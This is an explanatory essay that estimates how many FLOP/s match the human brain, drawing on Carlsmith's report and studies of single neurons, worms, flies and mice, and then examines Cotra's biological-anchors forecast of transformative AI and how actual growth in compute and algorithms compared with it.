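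These figures may not be a firm ceiling, because the brain may not work by ordinary arithmetic. In theory, a computer can do almost any calculation while erasing very few bits, by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. Carlsmith illustrates the problem by returning to his example of an old bridge. Suppose that every brick needs a pound of mortar, and that the builders used at most 100,000 pounds. If the bridge is brick, it has at most 100,000 bricks, but if it is steel, one can infer very little from the mortar about how many bricks would replace it.

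A better argument is that the brain is nowhere near this efficient. A single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the Landauer minimum, although it carries only a little information. The brain runs mainly on ATP molecules and can use at most about 2 × 10^20 of them a second. Paul Christiano, one of Carlsmith's advisers, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of these molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. If so, fewer than 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's computation. This argument depends mainly on how wasteful brain cells are, and very little on Landauer's limit. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted were not persuaded, but most of the other evidence also points to lower numbers.

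### Comparing communication

The last method estimates the brain's computation from how fast information moves around it. Christiano estimates very roughly that neurons send 10^11 bytes a second to their neighbours and 10^9 bytes a second over long distances. A V100 moves about 10^12 bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. Since the chip communicates faster than the brain on both measures, one might guess that it also computes at least as well, so the brain would need no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

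Matching the brain on memory instead of communication reverses the result, and there is no obvious reason to prefer communication. The V100 has about 3 × 10^10 bytes of memory. At one byte per synapse, storing the brain's synapses would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* uses a supercomputer test that measures how fast a machine can follow links through a large random network. If each spike through a synapse counts as following one link, the brain follows between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 links per second. In eight supercomputers, FLOP/s was a fairly steady multiple of links followed per second, and applying the same multiple to the brain gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Whether brains share that multiple is unknown. The estimate is also hardly an independent check on the first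 method, because its link count is the number of spikes through synapses.

### Enough, required and equivalent

Carlsmith weighs the four methods together and concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software. He gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. These are personal judgments. Carlsmith's training is in philosophy, and he warns that the experts he spoke to were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low numbers. His first conclusion also allows up to a nearly 50% chance that more than 10^15 is required.

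Older estimates cover a much wider range. Carlsmith collects several by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and AI Impacts lists three by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who studied what it would take to copy a human brain in software.

| Estimate | What the number covers | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, earlier figure | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by size | 10^14 |
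| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 connections, each making 200 calculations a second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Locating sounds, scaled up to the brain | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Upper limit for simulating an individual's personality | 10^19 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Copying a network of spiking neurons | 10^18 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Copying the neurons' electrical behaviour in detail | 10^22 |
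| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Copying the brain's chemistry as well | 10^25 |

Much of the disagreement is about what the computer is supposed to do. Moravec wanted a machine that could do the brain's job, while Sandberg and Bostrom wanted a copy of the brain, which can take far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of the 6502, an early home computer chip that originally ran at about a million clock cycles per second. When programmers simulated it transistor by transistor on a computer running at about a billion cycles per second, the simulated chip ran at only a thousand. Someone who argues that AI must wait for 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP/s therefore has to explain why it would need to copy the brain in such detail.

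People often confuse the resources that are **enough** for a task with those that are **required**. The old bridge's bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better design might use fewer. For a brain, the gap can be enormous. Multiplying two long numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, but a computer can do it with a single FLOP. Christiano suspects that the brain does at least some tasks about as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources. If he is right, the amount of computation that is enough would be close to the amount required, but Carlsmith did not investigate this.

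The number of FLOP/s equivalent to a brain is even harder to determine. The V100 is equivalent to 10^14 FLOP/s if one counts its arithmetic and to 2 × 10^19 if one counts its transistors. We know the first number is the useful one because engineers designed the chip to do arithmetic. Nobody knows which level of description is the useful one for the brain, or whether any single level is. Headlines that give the brain's speed as a single number usually rely on an unstated choice of level.

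### What a language model needs

The computation a language model uses is much easier to work out. For each token, nearly every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the cost is about 2 FLOP per active parameter. A model with 10^11 active parameters that writes 100 tokens a second therefore needs:

10^11 parameters × 2 FLOP × 100 tokens per second = 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s

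Relating each token to the earlier text takes additional computation, which grows with the length of the text, but the estimate is close enough without it for a comparison with the brain. The result is already within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, though near the bottom and 50 times below 10^15.

This result is easy to overinterpret, because it depends on the speed of 100 tokens a second, which is a commercial choice. At ten tokens a second, still faster than most people talk, the same model uses 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s and falls below the range. A company running a thousand copies at 100 tokens a second uses 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Neither change makes the model better or worse at a given task.

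Comparing the total computation used for a piece of work avoids part of this problem. A model that writes 100,000 tokens while solving a problem uses about 2 × 10^16 FLOP. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, a person who works on the same problem for an hour uses 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, or 180 times as much. If the two solutions are equally good, the model has done that job with less computation. If the model's solution is worse, the ratio does not show whether more computation would have helped.

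The comparison weakens the argument that AI must be far off because computers are too slow to run anything as capable as a brain. Ten V100s reach 10^15 FLOP/s, and even 10^17 would take only a thousand, far fewer chips than developers now use to train a large model. Reaching 10^21 would take ten million, which would make speed a serious obstacle again, but Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

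A computer also has to read data from memory quickly. If each of the 10^11 active parameters takes up 2 bytes, a chip generating text for one user has to read 2 × 10^11 bytes for every token, or 2 × 10^13 bytes a second at 100 tokens a second. A V100 can do the arithmetic for this with a fifth of its capacity, but it reads only 10^12 bytes a second, so the job would need about 20 of them. Companies reduce the problem by answering many users at once, since a chip can read a parameter once and use it for all of them. Carlsmith assumes that there is always enough memory and that data always arrives in time, so his figures can't show that any particular computer could do the brain's work.

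The biggest gap in the argument is the software. The worm *C. elegans* has just 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and biologists have had a map of them since 1986. At 100 FLOP per connection per millisecond, a simulation would need about 7 × 10^8 FLOP/s, less than a hundred-thousandth of what one V100 can do. Computers had been fast enough for a long time, yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, because nobody knew exactly what software to run.

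AI developers can get around some of this ignorance by training a model instead of writing out its rules, but training can take far more computation than running the finished model. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier that needed about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and a billion times as much for training. The date when fast enough hardware becomes available is therefore a poor guide to when AI will match people across all cognitive tasks. Such hardware may already have been on sale in 2020, when the best language model was GPT-3. Models have improved greatly since then, and the estimate of the brain's speed didn't indicate how long that would take.

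## Deciding how much biological detail matters

Counting synapses and counting spikes both leave out nearly everything that happens inside a brain cell. This omission rests on Carlsmith's assumption that only the signals a cell sends to other cells affect what a person does. The assumption is nearly true by definition, since a neuron has no other way to move a muscle. The dispute is over how simple a model of those signals can be. A cell may turn its inputs into spikes by a rule that takes enormous computation to reproduce, or it may send important signals that counting spikes would leave out.

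Carlsmith found that experts' views on how much biological detail matters depended a good deal on their starting point. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for proof that it needs more detail, while others start with the full biology and ask for proof that any of it can be left out. Either proof is hard to supply because nobody can yet record from all the synapses on one living neuron at once.

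Missing biological detail would have to raise estimates of the brain's computation by a large factor to undermine the claim that current hardware can match it. An Nvidia H100 chip, on sale since 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so a cluster of 100,000 performs about 10^20. With one such cluster, a big company could still match the brain's arithmetic if Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s were a thousand times too low, but not if it were a million times too low.

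### How much one neuron computes

A large neuron in the cortex receives thousands of inputs along its dendrites, the branching fibres that collect signals. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can amplify each other. Much of this amplification comes from NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapse that let in much more current when the surrounding branch is already active. The neuron's response therefore depends on which inputs arrive together and where, as well as on their sum.

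To measure how complex a single neuron is, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, fed random spikes to a detailed simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict its output, millisecond by millisecond, from the same inputs. This took a network with seven layers of 128 units each, though the published version (2021) gives a range of five to eight layers. By comparison, a network with a single hidden unit could imitate a textbook "integrate-and-fire" neuron, which sums its inputs and spikes when the sum passes a threshold. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated rat neuron, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

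The seven-layer network has about 10 million parameters. If each costs one FLOP every millisecond, replacing every neuron in the brain with such a network takes:

10^7 parameters × 1,000 times per second = 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron

10^10 FLOP/s × 10^11 neurons = 10^21 FLOP/s

That is ten times what the cluster of 100,000 chips can do. In *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power*, the cognitive scientist Davies concluded that if the result is right, simulating the brain at a biological level will take "staggeringly large computational resources".

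The multiplication treats every neuron as a large cortical cell. Counting only the roughly 16 billion neurons in the cortex gives 1.6 × 10^20, which is still large.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) gave a better reason for doubt in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. They suspected that the first network was large because its design suited the task badly. It had no internal memory, so it had to recompute the neuron's state each time from a long window of past inputs. They built a small network, the ELM neuron, with internal memories that fade over time, roughly as the voltage in a real cell does. One version also sums neighbouring inputs first, as a branch of a dendrite might. The networks in the table below all predict the spikes of the same simulated neuron about equally well. The last column again assumes one FLOP per parameter per millisecond.

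| Network | Parameters | Implied FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10 million | 10^21 |
| LSTM, an older standard design with memory | 266,000 | 3 × 10^19 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 5 × 10^18 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,000 | 8 × 10^17 |

A better network design lowered the estimate for the same neuron by a factor of more than a thousand. The figure of 10^21 therefore mostly reflected the kind of network used, and a still better design might lower the total again.

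The neuroscientists are still right that a neuron does more than one artificial unit. Spieler and colleagues found that their model needed 10 to 20 internal memories to make accurate predictions, and its accuracy dropped sharply when they simplified the way inputs combine. But the simulated neuron had 1,278 input channels, so an ordinary artificial unit with that many inputs would have 1,279 parameters. The smallest successful network had about six times as many parameters as that unit, while the first network had nearly 8,000 times as many.

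All of these networks imitate a simulation, and it is uncertain how closely the simulation matches living tissue. The random inputs are another weakness, and it isn't clear which way they bias the result. In a study by Ujfalussy and colleagues that Carlsmith describes, a model with a single nonlinear step predicted a simulated neuron's voltage with over 90% accuracy when the inputs resembled those in a living animal. But inputs that cluster on one branch reveal more of a dendrite's complexity, and a real brain may cluster them more than a random generator does.

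### The human neurons of July 2026

Beniaguev's neuron came from a rat, and human neurons are larger. *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, a July press release by Steigman (2026), announced that single human neurons perform far more complex computations than those of other mammals, though the only other mammal in the study was the rat. Idan Segev, who co-led the work at the Hebrew University, called the human neuron "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device".

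An earlier version of the study, by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, gives the method in full. The researchers simulated 12 human and 12 rat neurons. They kept the imitating network at three layers of 128 units and measured how badly it did on each neuron, using the formula:

complexity score = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

AUC is the chance that the network rates a millisecond with a spike higher than one without. A neuron scores 0 if the network imitates it almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, and 1 if the AUC is 0.9. The average score was 0.38 for human neurons and 0.22 for rat neurons.

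Those averages correspond to an AUC of about 0.994 for the human neurons and 0.997 for the rat neurons. Every simulated neuron spiked about once a second, so the network rated about six of the thousand or so spikeless milliseconds in a second above each real spike of a human neuron, and about three above each real spike of a rat neuron. The human neurons are about twice as hard to predict by this measure, but the score doesn't convert into FLOP/s, and even a factor of ten would barely change a claim about hardware.

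Other work by the same group is consistent with a modest difference. In a 2025 review, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues report that a simulated human neuron can produce about 25 separate NMDA-driven spikes in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 for a rat neuron. They also describe recordings of human dendrites that respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. A single artificial unit of the usual kind cannot do that, but three together can.

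Even the factor of two may be too high. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave all the neurons rat synapses, the gap between the species shrank, which means that much of the human advantage depends on how they modelled human NMDA receptors. Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) found that human dendrites generated NMDA spikes less readily than rodent ones, apparently because they are wider. Dolan (2026) adds, in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, that the simulations lacked some of the ion channels of living dendrites, and that the scores depend on which network is trained to imitate the neurons. Aizenbud and colleagues repeated part of the test with networks of two and seven layers, though, and the ranking of the neurons held up.

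### Signals that bypass the synapse

Neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue, and the brain has about 85 billion non-neuronal cells, including glia, which support neurons and may take part in computation. Carlsmith expects these to add little to an estimate based on counting spikes. A drifting chemical reaches many cells at once and usually acts over seconds or longer, so a simulation can use one value for a whole neighbourhood and update it ten times a second instead of a thousand. There are about as many glia as neurons, but thousands of times more synapses than glia. Electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells, are as fast as any signal in the brain, but the cortex has far fewer of them than chemical synapses.

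Learning involves complex processes at each synapse, most of them slow. If modeling them took 100 FLOP/s per synapse, the total for 10^15 synapses would be 10^17 FLOP/s, which is at the top of Carlsmith's range and a thousandth of what the large cluster can do.

A process can take little compute to simulate and still be essential. A simulated animal without the chemicals that signal hunger might follow every spike rule correctly and never look for food. This is a weak objection to the claim that hardware is sufficient, but a much stronger one to the idea that anyone with a wiring diagram and a fast computer could copy a brain.

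### A worm and a fly

The worm *C. elegans* is the usual cautionary example. Its 302 neurons were mapped long ago, but in 2020 Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its behaviour. Randi and colleagues found part of the reason in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They switched on neurons one at a time with light and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses differed from what models based on the wiring predicted. Some neurons influenced others they weren't directly connected to, sometimes in under a second, apparently by releasing small protein-like molecules called neuropeptides.

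So the assumption that drifting chemicals are slow doesn't always hold. Yet even a separate chemical link between every pair of the worm's neurons would add only about 91,000 links, which a laptop could easily handle. The obstacle was that researchers didn't know which links exist or what they do. Many of the worm's neurons also signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, so the worm is a poor test of models built around spikes.

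A simulation of the fruit fly brain gives a more encouraging result. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, using the same simple spiking rule for every neuron. The wiring diagram supplied the strength of each connection, and the predicted type of chemical transmitter determined whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the model predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. Experiments on real flies confirmed many of the predictions, and the model also performed well on a circuit for grooming the antennae.

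Neurons this simple need roughly 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s each, according to figures Carlsmith cites. That comes to less than 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s for the fly and about 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^11 human neurons, before counting the synapses. The model had no neuropeptides, electrical synapses or learning, and its neurons stayed silent until the researchers stimulated them. It mostly had to predict which neurons take part in a reflex-like action, which is a looser standard than predicting the exact timing of each spike. The fly model is therefore good evidence that simple neurons can capture some circuits, but much weaker evidence about memory or how an animal chooses between feeding and fleeing.

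### What a copy of a brain would take

People who want to emulate a brain, or run a copy of it in software, usually assume they need more detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates range from 10^15 FLOP/s for modeling groups of neurons to 10^43 for tracking single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, attendees mostly expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, though Carlsmith notes that they were hardly a random sample. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated about 10^18 for a very detailed simulation and 4 × 10^29 for one that follows the molecules in real time.

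A more recent simulation offers a check against an actual machine. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, and Japanese colleagues described a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on the Fugaku supercomputer. Scaling up Fugaku's capacity by number of neurons gives:

4 × 10^17 FLOP/s ÷ 10^7 neurons = 4 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron

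4 × 10^10 FLOP/s × 10^11 neurons = 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s

The simulation ran slower than a living cortex, so running it in real time at this level of detail would take an even bigger machine. But large simulations spend much of their time moving data, so a supercomputer's peak speed overstates how much arithmetic they do.

Numbers like these make it hard to copy a particular person, but AI doesn't need to copy anyone in particular to match people at, for example, all work done on a computer.

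### Doing the job without copying the parts

Imitating a part can take far more computation than doing its job. Counting transistors overstated the speed of the V100 chip 200,000-fold, and estimates based on a network that imitates a neuron may be too high for a similar reason, because the network has to reproduce every quirk of the cell whether or not the brain uses it. The single-neuron studies therefore show only how much computation one way of replacing a neuron takes. The most efficient way of doing what a million neurons do together may involve nothing that resembles a neuron.

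The brain is also noisy, which suggests that exact imitation is too strict a standard. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the chance that it releases any transmitter can be below 10%. The retina's responses to repeated showings of the same film have a correlation of only about 85 to 90%. In results that Carlsmith took from a talk by the neuroscientist Markus Meister, a simple model reached 80%, which left little for a more complicated model to explain. In one large simulation, altering a single spike reorganised the firing of the whole network within half a second. Real brains tolerate far bigger disturbances, so in most places they probably don't rely on the exact time of each spike. Exact timing does matter in some places. Barn owls, for example, locate sounds using spikes timed to within a fraction of a millisecond.

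However, prediction scores have a weakness that favours the neuroscientists. Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina, pointed out to Carlsmith that the scores don't reflect what a signal means. A model could score well by predicting nearly every signal correctly and still miss the one that indicates a tiger in the bushes.

Some people think the slowness of human behaviour points to a much lower number. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, 2025) estimates that people act at only about 10 bits a second. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second including spaces, and each character of English carries only about one bit because the earlier ones make it fairly predictable. Several other skills give similar rates, although the senses take in about 10^9 bits a second.

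The gap makes redundancy more plausible, meaning that billions of neurons may be doing work that far fewer could do. But it is weak evidence about FLOP/s, because a small output can require a large computation. For example, a computer could spend a week determining whether a number is prime and return a single bit. The estimate also covers deliberate choices but leaves out most of the constant adjustments that keep the typist upright in the chair.

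### Bodies and surroundings

Some critics reject the comparison altogether because they think a brain on its own is the wrong thing to measure. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a creature that can keep looking around doesn't need to store a detailed map. In the same year, the engineer Tad McGeer described a pair of mechanical legs whose shape and weight let them walk down a gentle slope without a motor or computer. Andy Clark and David Chalmers took the idea further in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook, and argued that the notebook is part of his memory.

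If these critics are right, the brain does less than people suppose, and replacing it should take less computation. Carlsmith asks only how many FLOP/s would fill the brain's role, not the body's, so the objection doesn't undermine his claim about hardware. It does count against the conclusion that a computer with 10^15 FLOP/s could do everything people do, including housework and surgery, because the computer would still lack a body, including legs like McGeer's.

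In a more radical version of this view, the brain has no fixed list of inputs to respond to, because what a person does now determines what they see next. A baby learns what a cup is by grabbing it, dropping it and watching what happens. If so, it could be very hard to train a system on recordings of other people's lives, which would be a reason to doubt that the right software will be easy to develop. But acting and then observing the result takes no special hardware. A program that runs code, reads the error message and tries again is in the same kind of loop, and for work done on a computer, it can act on the same files and tools that a human worker would use.

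## Turning brain computation into a forecast date

To turn Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how much computation training takes and when a developer will be able to afford it. The best-known attempt to work this out is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra. It tries to date "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that would make the world economy grow at roughly 30% a year instead of 3%.

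The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose several quantities from biology that might resemble the computation needed to train such an AI. These are the biological anchors.
2. Convert each anchor into training compute, in FLOP, for developers who have only the algorithms of 2020.
3. Give each anchor a weight, which is the probability that it is the right guide.
4. Project how much training compute a developer could buy in each later year, and how much further better algorithms would make it go. Forecasters call the product of the two effective compute.
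5. For each year, add up the probability that the requirement is no larger than the effective compute available. The year in which the total reaches 50% is the median forecast.

### The six anchors

Summaries differ on the number of anchors. Scott Alexander counts five in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his February 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, while Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists six. Cotra's report has six, plus a 10% chance that training would take more computation than any of them implies.

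| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does while a person grows up. Cotra allows 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity:

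10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra did not expect a machine to learn with so little computation. GPT-3 had been trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of reading, and DeepMind's program AlphaStar had played the video game StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes, yet neither was close to transformative. Babies may also get a head start from evolution. She therefore multiplied the anchor by 1,000, a factor she says she chose "somewhat arbitrarily". She then discounted the lowest values, because companies could already afford training runs of that size and would have paid for one if it produced a transformative model. These adjustments make the median in the table 10,000 times larger than the biological quantity it is based on.

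The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, some 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode worm, at 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 of these animals were alive at any time:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Alexander gives 10^45 for this anchor, which does not match the report. Cotra says she spent the least time on this anchor, and its estimate may be too high. By her figures, AlphaStar's entire training took less computation than animal brains performed in one second of evolution. If evolution were the right guide, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. The estimate may also be too low. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that it leaves out the large amount of computation needed to simulate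 the world the animals lived in.

The three horizon anchors have almost two thirds of the weight. They start from a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain, to allow for engineers' designs being cruder than nature's. If it resembled the networks of 2020, this model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain. Larger models need more training examples, and Cotra uses earlier research to estimate the number as 1,700 × parameters^0.8.

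How much each example costs depends on the "effective horizon", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether one version of the model is doing better than another. When a model predicts the next word, it gets feedback almost at once. When it runs a company, the feedback might take years. With a horizon of one year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, the calculation is:

10^16 FLOP/s × 3.2 × 10^7 seconds × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP

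Cotra ran the formula on ranges of values and got a median of 10^38. The typical horizon is about nine hours for the medium-horizon anchor and 32 seconds for the short-horizon anchor.

The case for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as quickly as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over many generations, so it may take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learns better. A shorter horizon may be enough because people training a model can reward a sensible step without waiting for its results, and skills learned over short periods may carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes.

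Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor is now ruled out because models can already do tasks that take people hours, yet are not artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any cognitive task a person can). This seems to confuse the length of a task with the length of a training example. If a model trained largely to predict the next word can do tasks that take people hours, that is some evidence that short-horizon training carries over to longer tasks.

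The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but replaces the number of parameters with the size of the human genome, about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than directly through all possible brains. With far fewer parameters, the model needs far fewer examples. Cotra offers a good test of this idea. A mouse's genome is about as long as a person's, so if the genome anchor were right, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game within an hour should have cost about $2 million to train in 2020. Researchers had tried to build such a model and failed. Under the horizon anchors, the same model would have cost about $200 million, so its absence is weaker evidence against them.

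No measurement determines the weights. Cotra gives an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount of compute or less would be enough, but she can see how someone might say one third, which would push the median requirement above the long-horizon anchor. With her own weights, the three anchors that need the least compute make up 35% and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%, so the median falls in the medium-horizon range. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* puts the median at about 10^35 FLOP.

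### After the first 10^24 FLOP

Training runs soon passed the unadjusted lifetime figure. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, according to Alexander. *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 post by John Crox, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly 3 × 10^25. The first run above 10^24 therefore came between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Chatbots became useful to many people, but world economic growth did not rise towards 30%.

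This counts against the idea that a lifetime's worth of brain computation is enough, which Cotra had not believed either. There is also modest evidence against her adjusted figure. Crox estimates that o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024, had an effective compute of about 10^27 FLOP relative to the algorithms of 2022. If algorithms had improved about threefold a year since 2020, that is roughly 10^28 FLOP relative to the algorithms of 2020, which is the lifetime anchor's median in the table. Under that anchor, a model like o1 therefore had about an even chance of being transformative. It was not, which is evidence against the anchor with a likelihood ratio of about one half.

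By these estimates, training GPT-4 took about 30 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime. People still sometimes argue that AI must be near human level because a model has passed one lifetime's computation, but that argument would have applied just as well in 2023.

### The record of brain-based dates

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the method back to Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. All three based their predictions on the brain's computing speed and did not separately estimate the computation needed for training.

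Moravec's first date was wrong because the software didn't exist, although the hardware did. By 2010 the fastest supercomputers performed more than 10^15 operations a second, well above either of his estimates for the brain. Kurzweil and Legg's date has not yet passed and looks much more plausible than it did in 2020. If it turns out to be right, that will be only weak evidence for the method, because the same method also gave 2010 and 2040.

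Cotra's model gave a probability of about 46% that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The probability reached 50% in about 2052. Her own median was 2050, and in August 2022 she moved it to 2040. The uncertainty was large from the start. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the model's probabilities for 2036 as 18% with Cotra's best-guess settings, 2% with conservative ones and 45% with aggressive ones. Transformative AI in 2035 would therefore not refute the report, though it would favour forecasters who gave that outcome more than 18%.

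In 2023, Tom Davidson extended the model by adding a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of the research that improves AI. He summarises his framework in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Alexander says the extension moved the median from 2053 to 2043, while Crox gives about 2040 for the original settings of Davidson's interactive model.

Some of these dates are for different events. Davidson asks when AI will be able to do every cognitive task as well as a professional, but Cotra's transformative AI also has to make the whole economy grow much faster. Laws and the time it takes to build factories and robots could delay that growth. Someone can expect AGI in 2030 and Cotra's tenfold growth in 2045 without contradiction, so a shift in expectations about AGI doesn't by itself show that 2050 was a bad guess for transformative AI.

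### How fast effective compute grew

Alexander nevertheless thinks Cotra's date is about 20 years too late, and that most of the error comes from the fourth step. Drawing on Crox's work, he says effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year, because each year developers have used 3.6 times as much physical compute and made their algorithms 3.0 times as efficient. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Their estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year instead of 200%.

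Cotra had warned that she knew least about algorithms. Her main source was a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that by 2019 it took 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, a leading image classifier of 2012, which is a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Cotra lowered the rate because she thought progress on a narrow task with a clear score would be faster than progress towards transformative AI. Progress towards transformative AI seems to have been faster instead, and even the original 1.7 would have been far too low. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the big improvements for matching AlexNet, an easy task, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room for them.

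Alexander's account gives 3.6 as both the measured growth in physical compute and the expected growth in effective compute. That may be a coincidence, but the text of Crox's post gives different figures for both. There, physical compute grows four- to fivefold a year and effective compute about 12-fold, while Davidson's model predicted only about 2.5-fold growth in effective compute. The settings listed in the post imply that the model had physical compute growing about 1.9-fold and algorithms improving about 1.25-fold, so it underestimated each by a factor of a little over two. On these figures, better algorithms explain slightly more than half of the error (measured in orders of magnitude), compared with about three quarters on Alexander's. It is safer to say that physical compute grew and algorithms improved faster than predicted than to attribute the error to algorithms alone.

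Progress in algorithms is also much harder to measure than chips or spending. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI concludes that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate between 16- and 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. But this measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls, and matching an ability may be easier than reaching a new one. If algorithms had improved 16-fold a year since 2020 and physical compute had grown 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would have grown by 12 orders of magnitude in less than seven years, and AGI would be expected by early 2027 on Cotra's median requirement. Anyone who accepts such a high rate for the most advanced models, and doesn't expect AGI that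 soon, has to conclude the requirement is higher than 10^35.

### What a wrong anchor does to the date

The effect of each error on the date is easy to calculate if growth is constant:

years = orders of magnitude to cross / log10(yearly growth factor)

Going from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to a requirement of 10^35 means crossing 12 orders of magnitude.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross 12 orders | Date, starting in 2020 | Effect of a tenfold error in the requirement |
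|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (expected, per Crox) | 30.2 | 2050 | 2.5 years |
| 3.6-fold (expected, per Alexander) | 21.6 | 2042 | 1.8 years |
| 10.7-fold (measured, per Alexander) | 11.7 | 2032 | 1.0 year |
| 12-fold (measured, per Crox) | 11.1 | 2031 | 0.9 years |

The 3.6-fold row gives 2042, about ten years earlier than Cotra's model did. This is partly because growth slows down in that model, which, for instance, limits spending on a training run to 1% of the economy. The simple formula is still good enough to compare the errors. Replacing 3.6 with 10.7 makes the date ten years earlier, but making the requirement ten times larger or smaller moves it by only one or two years.

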